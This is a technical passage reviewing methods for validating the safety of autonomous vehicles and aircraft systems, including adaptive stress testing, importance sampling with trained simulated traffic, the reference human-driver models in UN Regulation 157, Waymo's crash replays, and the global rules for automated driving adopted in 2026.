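*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of them. It found collisions in all three scenarios tested, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame. In one, the pedestrian stepped into the road and moved towards the car. Crashes like this don't help engineers improve the car.

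The remaining scenario did reveal a fault. The pedestrian started further from the road and kept walking, and the car hit them because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The remedy was to make the software also account for people beyond the edge of the road. The pedestrian's behaviour was also much less unusual in this crash than in the others. Its best score was −1.7, compared with −62 and −52, where zero would mean that the pedestrian behaved exactly as the model predicted.

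Koren and colleagues concluded that the definition of failure was too broad, because it included every collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, narrowed it with Mobileye's RSS rules, which classify the car's behaviour at each moment as proper or improper. A crash now counted as a failure only if

(time steps with improper behaviour) / (all time steps) > f_crit

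where the tester chooses the threshold f_crit. For runs without such a crash, the reward no longer depended on the distance to the pedestrian but on the share of improper behaviour.

The researchers trained the search with each reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each version. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. In a typical case, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it, a failure that engineers can work on.

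The same researchers also tried to keep the search from repeatedly finding one kind of crash. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the original method returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian approached a car that had already stopped. They then added a bonus for failures in which the cars and pedestrians took different paths than in earlier failures. Of the 25 new failures, 15 were still caused by the pedestrian, but in four the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed too closely. This experiment didn't use the RSS rules, and the researchers left combining the two changes to future work.

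Excluding crashes in which the car is not at fault makes the results more useful to engineers, but the results then depend on how the rules assign blame. A search that uses the RSS rules could overlook a car that is often hit from behind without being at fault. Corso and colleagues warn that the assumed acceleration and braking limits affect which failures the search finds.

### From one failure to many

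A search for the single most likely failure can miss others that are almost as likely. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents a method that tries to generate failures in proportion to their probability. The method works backwards from crashes to estimate the probability of a crash from each situation, then makes the disturbances that lead towards crashes more frequent. In the paper's simulation, another driver accelerates hard with a probability of one in a thousand at each time step. If the probability of a crash were one in two after hard acceleration and one in a thousand after anything else the driver might do, the method would make the driver accelerate hard at that moment in about a third of its runs. In experiments at a simulated junction, it found more failures than the other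 methods tested.

More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision avoidance system. A neural network steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with limits on how sharply they can turn to keep their courses realistic. Much of the simulator's internal state is hidden, so the network has a memory of its earlier observations. The ship under test collided in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used to train the network, compared with 58 for a similar network without memory. An earlier version of the method had found only near collisions.

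Sitorus and colleagues also report that the trained network can be made effective against a different version of the collision avoidance system. If that holds more widely, testers could reuse much of their work after an update. But the reward doesn't depend on fault, and it encourages the other ships to steer an intercepting course. Some of the 68 collisions may therefore have been unavoidable for any system, like those with the pedestrians who walked into cars.

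### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found no near collision. They say that either none was reachable from the starting position or the search missed it. Since the search kept finding more near collisions when it had more computing time, one was probably reachable in some of the 82. In theory, tree search is guaranteed to find the best path only as the number of runs grows without limit.

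An unsuccessful search doesn't give a failure rate either. By the zero-failure bound, 2,000 independent random runs without a near collision would show with 95% confidence that the rate in that encounter was below 0.15%. The bound doesn't apply to 2,000 runs of an adaptive search, because the search doesn't sample disturbances in their natural proportions and each run depends on earlier ones.

A search that finds no near collision can still be evidence that none is reachable. Suppose an assessor believes that 30% of encounters contain a reachable near collision, and that the search succeeds in half of those encounters. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the encounter contains one falls from 30% to about 18%. Doing this calculation for a real system requires knowing how often the search misses a failure, which can only be measured on a set of encounters whose failures are already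 known.

Only a proof can rule out failures, and Lee and colleagues note that proofs for systems of this size often rely on simplified models or cover only part of the system. Even a perfect search would cover only the disturbances in the simulator, so the ACAS X experiments could not have found a near collision caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who never obeyed the advisory. The experiments contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, but the estimates of its failure rate came from random simulations of more than 80 million encounters.

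## Simulated traffic in which crashes are made more frequent

Unlike adaptive stress testing, importance sampling can measure a failure rate. Both methods make dangerous disturbances more common, but importance sampling draws them with known probabilities, so testers can correct for the change afterwards. Researchers at the University of Michigan, among them Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, use it to test self-driving cars in simulated traffic. They want to avoid driving most of the hundreds of millions of miles in the RAND estimate.

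### How the weights work

Suppose the driver ahead of a self-driving car brakes hard on one trip in 1,000, and the car fails to stop in a fifth of those cases. A plain simulation of 10,000 trips would contain about ten cases of hard braking and two crashes. A tester can instead make the driver brake hard on half of all trips, so that 1,000 trips contain about 500 cases of hard braking and 100 crashes. Hard braking is then 500 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. That makes 0.2 crashes in 1,000 trips, or two in 10,000, the same rate as in the plain simulation.

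In general, let x stand for everything random that happens in a run. Let p(x) be its natural probability and q(x) its probability under the sampler, the altered distribution from which the tester draws the runs. The weight of a run is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)·F(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

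Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) = Σ p(x)·F(x)

The right-hand side is the true failure rate. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every course of events that could naturally end in failure.

To see how many runs this can save, let μ be the failure rate. With plain simulation, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of μ, is

√( (1 − μ) / (n·μ) )

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 10⁸ runs, of which about 100 will be failures. Suppose that one run in ten fails under the sampler, and that every failure has the same weight, which must then be 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The only uncertainty is in the share of runs that fail, so 0.1 replaces μ in the formula and the relative error becomes 3/√n, which reaches 10% after 900 runs. With a sampler this good, 900 runs would also be enough for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, because the true rate no longer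 appears in the formula.

A perfect sampler would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every weight would equal the failure rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly. But to build it, a tester would already have to know every failure and its probability.

### Why long drives are harder

A drive through traffic contains thousands of random decisions by other drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

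w = Π p(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Here s_k is the traffic situation at step k and u_k is what the other vehicles do next.

Small changes build up quickly in such a product. Suppose ten vehicles each make one decision a second for 100 seconds, and a tester raises the chance that each decision is aggressive from its natural 1% to 2%. If nearly all of the 1,000 decisions have no effect on whether the car crashes, changing them multiplies the number of runs needed by about 160, with no benefit. For a drive twice as long, the factor is about 26,000. The number grows because some crashes get very large weights and others very small ones, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

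Any decision that keeps its natural probability has a ratio of one, so it does not change the product. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, therefore let most simulated vehicles drive naturally most of the time and alter only a few decisions at critical moments. They can do this because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles caused about 91.5% of motor vehicle crash deaths.

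The software identifies critical moments by scoring each possible manoeuvre. The score, as described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. A sharp cut-in with a probability of one in 1,000 and a one in ten chance of causing a crash scores 10⁻⁴. Gentle braking with a probability of one in five and a one in a million chance of causing a crash scores 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the software doesn't make it more frequent. Testers usually don't know how the car under test will react, so the software estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead. An inaccurate model makes the test less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as every dangerous manoeuvre keeps some probability of being simulated.

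### Training the other drivers

The 2021 method used hand-written rules to set how often a vehicle made a dangerous manoeuvre. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced those rules with a neural network. At a critical moment, the network sets the probability, between 0.1% and 99.9%, that the most threatening vehicle will make its most dangerous manoeuvre. That vehicle's other manoeuvres keep their natural proportions to one another, and all the other vehicles drive naturally.

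The network learns by trial and error. A training run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash scores

−w·w_b

where w is the weight of the run under the network's current probabilities and w_b is its weight under the probabilities that generated it. The average penalty works out as the average of the squared weights of crashes, which determines how many runs the finished test will need. The network improves its score by making likely crashes common enough that none of them has a large weight.

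Almost every moment of a drive is uneventful, and training on such moments mostly adds noise. Dense reinforcement learning discards them and links the critical moments together. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. In a separate exercise, where the only aim was to cause crashes, a network trained on just the critical moments learned to do so, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

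In one version of the training, Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own training runs. Crashes became more frequent as training went on, as intended, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A network that generates its own training data can avoid penalties by no longer producing the crashes with large weights, and its later training data then lack the examples that would correct the error. The underestimate disappeared when the researchers switched to training runs from a fixed source, in which the dangerous manoeuvre had a 1% probability at critical moments.

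### A real car among simulated ones

Feng and colleagues first tested driving models in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. SUMO's standard drivers never crash, so they replaced them with drivers modelled on recordings of real traffic. They then tested a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, on two Michigan test tracks, the 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the urban streets of Mcity. The other cars existed only in SUMO. Their positions reached the Lincoln by radio with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and data on the Lincoln's movements went back to the simulator.

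The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain testing | With trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway loop | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
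| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The paper describes its method as 10³ to 10⁵ times faster than plain testing, but the lower figure is the better guide. Testing on the highway loop with the realistic traffic models would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers used simpler models of the other drivers on the tracks. No real car drove the 25 million laps that plain testing would need. The speed-up also leaves out the computation needed to train the traffic on a cluster with 500 processor cores, although the trained traffic worked on a second driving model without retraining.

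In the 400-metre test, 0.32% of the runs with trained traffic ended in a crash, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, but the test was only 2,100 times as fast. Most of the difference comes from the unequal weights, which meant that testing with trained traffic needed about 290 crashes to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

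Feng and colleagues checked their estimated crash rate against 234 million plain runs of the same simulation, and the two rates agreed. But at the natural rate, those runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the plain estimate has a margin of error of about 27%. The comparison rules out a large bias in the method, but a bias of 20% could easily go undetected. The researchers also compared the rates of different types of crash, and the plain runs contain even fewer examples of each.

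The track tests covered the Lincoln's decisions and steering but not its ability to detect other cars, because the Lincoln received their positions by radio. The disturbances came from other vehicles on roads of various shapes. Feng and colleagues say testers could add weather and other conditions if they collected enough data on them.

### Failures that the sampler doesn't produce

Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong estimate if it misses one kind of failure. Suppose a system can fail in two unrelated ways, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶. A sampler produces one kind of failure in a tenth of its runs, with equal weights, and never produces the other. After 900 runs, the estimate will be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, with a standard error of 10%. The true rate is ten standard errors higher, but the tester could not discover this from the results.

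The estimate is biased here because the sampler gives one kind of failure a probability of zero. A tiny probability would be hardly better. If the sampler produced that kind of failure once in a million runs, the estimate would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. But in 99.9% of those repetitions, none of the 900 runs would contain that failure, and the estimate would still be half the true rate. In the rest, a single such failure with a weight of 0.5 would push the estimate to more than 500 times the true rate.

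*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and it falls in about two runs out of 100,000. A standard sampler, which repeatedly adjusts itself to resemble the failures it has found so far, learned to push in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little from trial to trial that they looked reliable. Plain simulation with the same number of runs was also inaccurate, but its estimates varied widely, so a tester would have known not to trust them.

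### Covering more kinds of failure

The standard sampler applied the same distribution of pushes whatever the pendulum was doing. The paper's method uses a neural network to choose the distribution at each moment based on the state of the system. The network learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was leaning, so it produced falls to both sides. The method's estimates were on average 4% too low. To give the network something to learn from before it has found many failures, the method temporarily counts near-failures as partial failures.

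The method was also more accurate than the alternatives on three larger problems: a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a system that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground. Its average error was 6% or less on all four problems. The failure rates were between two and seven in 100,000, high enough for ten million plain runs to provide a reference value. This check would not be available for failures as rare as one in a billion.

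*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method, for simulators that are slow to run. It fits a fast statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the tests run so far. The model predicts whether the system would fail on an untested input and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the method picks three new inputs to test: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. The tester then applies the model to a grid of 250,000 inputs and adds up the natural probabilities of those for which it predicts failure.

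Testing uncertain areas protects against missing a kind of failure. Moss and colleagues tried the method with 90 runs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. When they tested only along the predicted boundary, the average error was 94%, because the method kept refining the edge of one region. Testing only in uncertain areas reduced the error to 4.4%, and combining all three kinds of test reduced it to 3.6%.

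They also applied it to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A flight simulator generated images for different distances and angles of approach, and a test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures, whereas plain sampling would have found about six. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, while plain sampling would need about 17,000 for a standard error of 10%. The true rate is unknown, so nobody can say how accurate the estimate is.

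Two of the researchers worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft. In 2023 the team wrote that they were using the method to supplement the FAA's certification of the machine-learned parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the usual DO-178C procedures. Those procedures set no target failure rate for software. But Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends heavily on how often they assume each angle and distance occurs, and they recommend learning those frequencies from flight data. Their test also varied only two inputs. With four inputs at the same resolution, the grid would have more than 60 billion points, so larger problems need another way of adding up the probabilities.

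More recent work focuses on samplers that adapt without settling on too few kinds of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that two earlier adaptive methods gave biased estimates, and that the bias grew when failures were rarer or runs fewer, which is when testers most need importance sampling. The paper's own method was "essentially unbiased" in most but not all cases. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a sampler that rarely tried inputs far from known failures missed one of three failure regions. The paper proposes a distribution with heavier tails, which produces distant inputs more often. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several samplers that repel one another, so that they spread over different failure regions,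 and reserves some effort for exploration.

Adding a small share of ordinary runs is not enough exploration. If a tester drew every tenth run from the natural distribution, every possible failure would have a nonzero probability, and the estimate would be unbiased in theory. But in the earlier example, those ordinary runs would produce the missing kind of failure only once in 20 million runs of the whole test, so the estimate would still be wrong in practice.

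Another line of work replaces the usual error bar with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of runs, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes. One tool that the paper discusses is Hoeffding's inequality. If no failure can have a weight above M, an estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ after

n = M² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

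runs. In the ideal example, M is 10⁻⁵, and 95% confidence in an estimate within 10% of the true rate takes about 18,000 runs. But M has to cover every failure that could occur, including the kinds that the tester has never seen. If the sampler almost never produces one of them, its weight could be thousands of times larger, and n grows with the square of M.

A tester can check the sampler by calculating the weight it would give to each failure found by adaptive stress testing. A very large weight means that the sampler undersamples a kind of failure that contributes to the risk.

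In all these examples except the artificial problems, the randomness comes from the surroundings or the sensors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to AI agents whose own random choices cause the failure. The method changes the numbers inside the agent's neural network until the bad outcome becomes common, then corrects for the change. The researchers tested it on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared its results with independent estimates of each probability.

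### Whether simulated crashes match real ones

Even a perfect sampler gives only the failure rate in the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue that showing that a simulator is realistic is as hard as showing that the car is safe. Suppose testers have confirmed that the simulator predicts one version's crash rate to within one in a billion. The developer then releases a new version that, once in 100 million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because nobody had reason to model it for the old version. Its prediction for the new version would then be wrong by ten times the confirmed margin, even though the earlier validation was correct.

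Validation for one version of the driving software doesn't automatically carry over to the next. How much this matters depends on the target failure rate. An error of one in 100 million invalidates a claim of one failure in a billion, but it hardly matters if the target is one in 100,000. A simulator can also be good enough to reject an unsafe car but not to approve a safe one.

The weights in importance sampling depend on the natural probabilities of rare manoeuvres, which are the manoeuvres with the least data. For the 2021 simulator, Feng and colleagues used recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan, limited to highway driving in daylight on dry roads. They had to estimate probabilities for many combinations of speed and distance from about 14,000 lane changes, which is far too few to measure how often drivers make a manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million.

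Feng and colleagues compared about 20,000 kilometres of simulated traffic with recordings of real driving and found that the distributions of speeds, and of the gaps between vehicles, matched closely. Two widely used traffic models produced distributions that looked unnatural, but other researchers had fitted those models to data from Virginia and Shanghai. Feng and colleagues had no access to that data, so they could not make a proper comparison.

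This is evidence about ordinary driving. At the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, 20,000 kilometres of real traffic would contain about 0.02 crashes, so the comparison can't show whether simulated crashes are as frequent as real ones. The simulator also simplifies how drivers interact, since they all choose their manoeuvres independently at each step and every lane change takes one second. The 2023 comparisons of crash types, crash speeds and near misses don't provide the missing evidence about crashes, because they compare one simulation with another.

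*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that existing simulations of dangerous traffic are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur. Its simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. This could make familiar kinds of crash more realistic, but past crashes can't show how people will react to a manoeuvre no car has made before.

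For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative set of safe simulated approaches in a real aircraft and comparing the results with the simulation. Road testers can do the same with ordinary manoeuvres, but not with crashes.

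## Collisions that a competent driver would have avoided

A crash rate, simulated or real, includes collisions that no driver could have prevented. Mobileye's rules deal with these by checking who failed to keep a safe distance or respond properly. Vehicle regulators instead simulate a competent human driver in the same situation and expect the automated car to avoid any collision that driver avoids.

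The method comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake within a lane, and the human driver takes over when the system signals. They can operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h two years later. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

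The regulation forbids a system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. The regulation applies this test to three situations: when another car cuts in, when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, and when the car ahead brakes suddenly. A separate clause, much like Mobileye's fifth rule, requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The simulated driver is therefore a minimum standard, and the drafters expected automated cars to prevent some collisions that humans could not.

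### Noticing, reacting and braking

The regulation describes two reference drivers, and testers can take guidance from either. One of them always waits for a fixed time before it brakes. When another car cuts in, it goes through these steps:

1. It ignores small sideways movements, because all cars wander a little. It notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
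2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

This fixed-delay driver never steers. If the car ahead brakes, the 0.4 seconds begin when its deceleration passes 5 m/s². The regulation doesn't explain where the constants come from.

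The other reference driver anticipates collisions by using the other car's sideways speed to predict whether the two cars' paths will cross. It then compares the gap between the cars with the distances it would need to brake gently and to brake hard. It starts to brake 0.75 seconds after it detects a risk. The model uses fuzzy logic to rate danger on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver brakes at up to 4 m/s² while the risk is mild and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. For example, it brakes at 5 m/s² if the critical danger value is 0.5.

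For cut-ins, the regulation also contains a simple formula. The system must avoid the collision if

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and T is the time to collision in seconds, which is the gap divided by v. Testers measure T at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula applies if the other car keeps to a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Multiplying by v turns the limit into a gap of v²/12 + 0.35·v, which is the distance a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

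### A car cuts in at 30 km/h

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, travelling at 30 km/h, starts to move across at one metre per second. The closing speed is 8.33 metres per second, so under the formula the automated car must avoid a collision if T is more than 1.04 seconds, which means a gap of more than 8.7 metres. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres, the other car's tyre takes 1.15 seconds to reach the measuring point. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres in that time, so the requirement applies if the gap was more than 18.3 metres when the other car began to move across.

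The fixed-delay driver needs a gap of 19.7 metres, while the anticipating driver needs only 14 metres. The other car takes 0.375 seconds to leave its normal wandering zone, and the fixed-delay driver starts braking 1.15 seconds after that. The gap shrinks by 12.7 metres before this driver brakes and by another 7 metres before the speeds match. The anticipating driver detects the conflict as soon as the other car moves. It brakes less hard but starts 0.775 seconds sooner.

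The table gives the same calculation for other speeds. Each figure is the smallest gap at which the collision is preventable, measured when the other car begins to move across.

| Speed of the car cutting in | Formula | Fixed-delay driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 11 m | 12 m | 8 m |
| 30 km/h | 18 m | 20 m | 14 m |
| 20 km/h | 27 m | 28 m | 21 m |
| 10 km/h | 37 m | 38 m | 30 m |

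If the car travelling at 30 km/h cuts in 16 metres ahead, the fixed-delay driver hits it at a closing speed of about 26 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable by that standard. The anticipating driver avoids it, so an automated car that crashed here would pass by the fixed-delay standard but fail by the anticipating one.

### How competent the reference drivers are

The anticipating driver model comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared it with the two models then in the regulation and with Mobileye's RSS. They treated the other three as drivers who either do nothing or brake fully, whereas a defensive driver often slows gently before an emergency. They found that this anticipation greatly reduced the number of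 unpreventable situations. Their model was also the best at classifying real traffic situations, and they proposed adding it to the regulation to set a higher standard.

That check used everyday motorway driving, in which emergencies are rare. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the regulation's two reference drivers on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of volunteers' driving. In each one, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers replaced the volunteer's braking with each reference driver's response. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

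The fixed-delay driver crashed in three of the events. It braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the volunteer had. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly, and a driver that always waits the same time can't react sooner when the danger is more urgent. The anticipating driver had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events. In five it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

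The volunteers' record is perfect partly because the researchers excluded crashes when they chose the events. This probably made little difference, since only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove no better than average, and perhaps worse. A competent and careful driver should have done at least as well, so the fixed-delay model's three crashes are good evidence that it is too slow for sudden cut-ins.

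A reference driver that brakes too early is also a problem. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the next lane, as cars often do, and two seconds later swerves into it. The anticipating driver may slow down at the drift and avoid the collision, while a careful human would have ignored the drift and crashed. Regulators would then call the collision preventable and hold the automated car to a standard that no human meets. The fixed-delay driver causes the opposite error, where regulators could approve a car that crashes where ordinary people don't.

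Reducing a traffic situation to a few parameters, as the regulation does, also affects the results. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares recorded situations with such simplified versions and finds that the size of the effect depends on the driver model and the pass criteria.

Attentive drivers also differ in how fast they react, so some may avoid a collision that others can't. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes simulating this variation and calling a collision preventable if the probability that an attentive driver avoids it is above a threshold. In the example with the car at 30 km/h, suppose drivers' total delay is spread evenly between 0.75 and 1.55 seconds, instead of always being 1.15. If the gap is 19 metres, about 40% of drivers avoid the collision, although a driver with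 the fixed 1.15-second delay doesn't. The collision is therefore preventable with a threshold of 30% but not with one of 50%, so the result depends on a threshold that someone has to choose explicitly.

### Fatal crashes in Arizona, replayed

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has its own reference driver, NIEON, which stands for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model's response time depends on surprise, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains. The simulated driver reacts quickly if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly if the danger develops gradually. This addresses the main weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the fixed-delay driver.

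Waymo first simulated its own software in fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where it runs taxis. Its researchers reconstructed 72 crashes and replaced one human driver at a time with the software, which gave 91 simulations. *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo's paper on the study, distinguishes the initiator, who made the unexpected move that led to the crash, from the responder, who had to react to it. The software avoided the collision in all 52 simulations where it replaced the initiator and in 82% of the 39 where it replaced the responder.

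The perfect score is weak evidence that the software handles emergencies well. In one crash, the human initiator was speeding and ran a red light. The simulated car kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light, so there was no emergency to handle. The responder simulations are a harder test because the other driver still makes the dangerous move.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, compared Waymo's software with NIEON in responder simulations. They left out crashes in which another vehicle struck the responder from behind. In 16 of the remaining simulations, the Waymo car came into conflict with the other vehicle and had to respond. NIEON avoided 10 of these 16 collisions, made five less severe and failed to improve one. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software reduced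 it by 93%. Scanlon and colleagues report that the software did better in every event, but this can only be true of the six collisions that NIEON failed to avoid, because the software could at best match NIEON in the other 10.

Sixteen conflicts are a small sample, all from one area, and Waymo designed both the software and the reference driver. The company also uses NIEON in a broader set of collision avoidance tests, one of its many methods for deciding whether the software is ready. Waymo (2022) reports that its software consistently matches or outperforms NIEON in these tests.

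The choice of crashes limits what any such replay can show. The human drivers failed in every Chandler crash, so new software could only do as well or better at avoiding them. The replay leaves out situations that humans handled safely and the software might not. The near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues used have the opposite limitation, because the humans avoided every collision and a model could only match them or do worse. A fair comparison needs both kinds of event. The ACAS X researchers similarly searched for failures of the new system and then for failures of the old one.

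### What the other driver would have done

Simulating what would have happened with a different driver also requires an assumption about how other road users would have responded. Olleja and colleagues made the other car follow its recorded path whatever the reference driver did. This is reasonable for the last second before an impact, when the other driver has little time to react, but less so earlier.

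Suppose a driver turns across the path of an oncoming car, whose human driver doesn't brake. In the replay, the automated car that replaces the oncoming one brakes early, the turning car completes its recorded turn, and the two miss each other. On a real road, the turning driver might have seen the oncoming car slow down, panicked and stopped in its lane. The replay would then be wrong to count the collision as avoided. The replay could also count a collision that the turning driver would have avoided by using the extra time to get clear. According to Claims Journal (2021), Waymo acknowledged that people might misread an automated car or react to it differently than to a human driver.

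A more serious weakness is that the reference driver starts from whatever position the automated car was in. Suppose an automated car follows another at 60 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The fixed-delay driver needs a gap of 25 metres to stop in time, so it crashes too. Testers then conclude that the collision was unpreventable, even though a careful driver would never have followed so closely.

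Regulation No. 157 guards against this example with a separate rule requiring a gap of at least 26.7 metres at that speed. It also requires the system to anticipate danger when interacting with other road users. But the regulation can't specify a safe distance for every situation, and a car could still approach a blind bend too fast or stay beside a lorry that is about to change lanes.

NIEON has the same limitation because it takes over Waymo's car at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose. The comparison therefore measures only how well each one avoids a collision once a conflict has begun. If the software drove carelessly beforehand, NIEON would start at the same disadvantage. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues object more generally in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions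 and lack a comprehensive measure of how well a car drives. To detect careless driving, testers would have to start the reference driver much earlier, which would require a model of ordinary driving as well as emergency braking.

### The legal standard in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They will also need to have their safety management audited, monitor the cars in service and report on their performance. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But an official of the responsible UN working party gave the date as January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First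 global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and the British government had also expected early 2027.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved car in all of them without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not require members to accept one another's approvals.

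The new rules keep the human benchmark, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as the British Department for Transport quotes them in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the same minimum using the phrase "careful and competent", which British law already uses to judge human drivers, as the department notes in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

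The department proposes to require only that an autonomous system be as safe as a competent driver. It argues that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired. Industry replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

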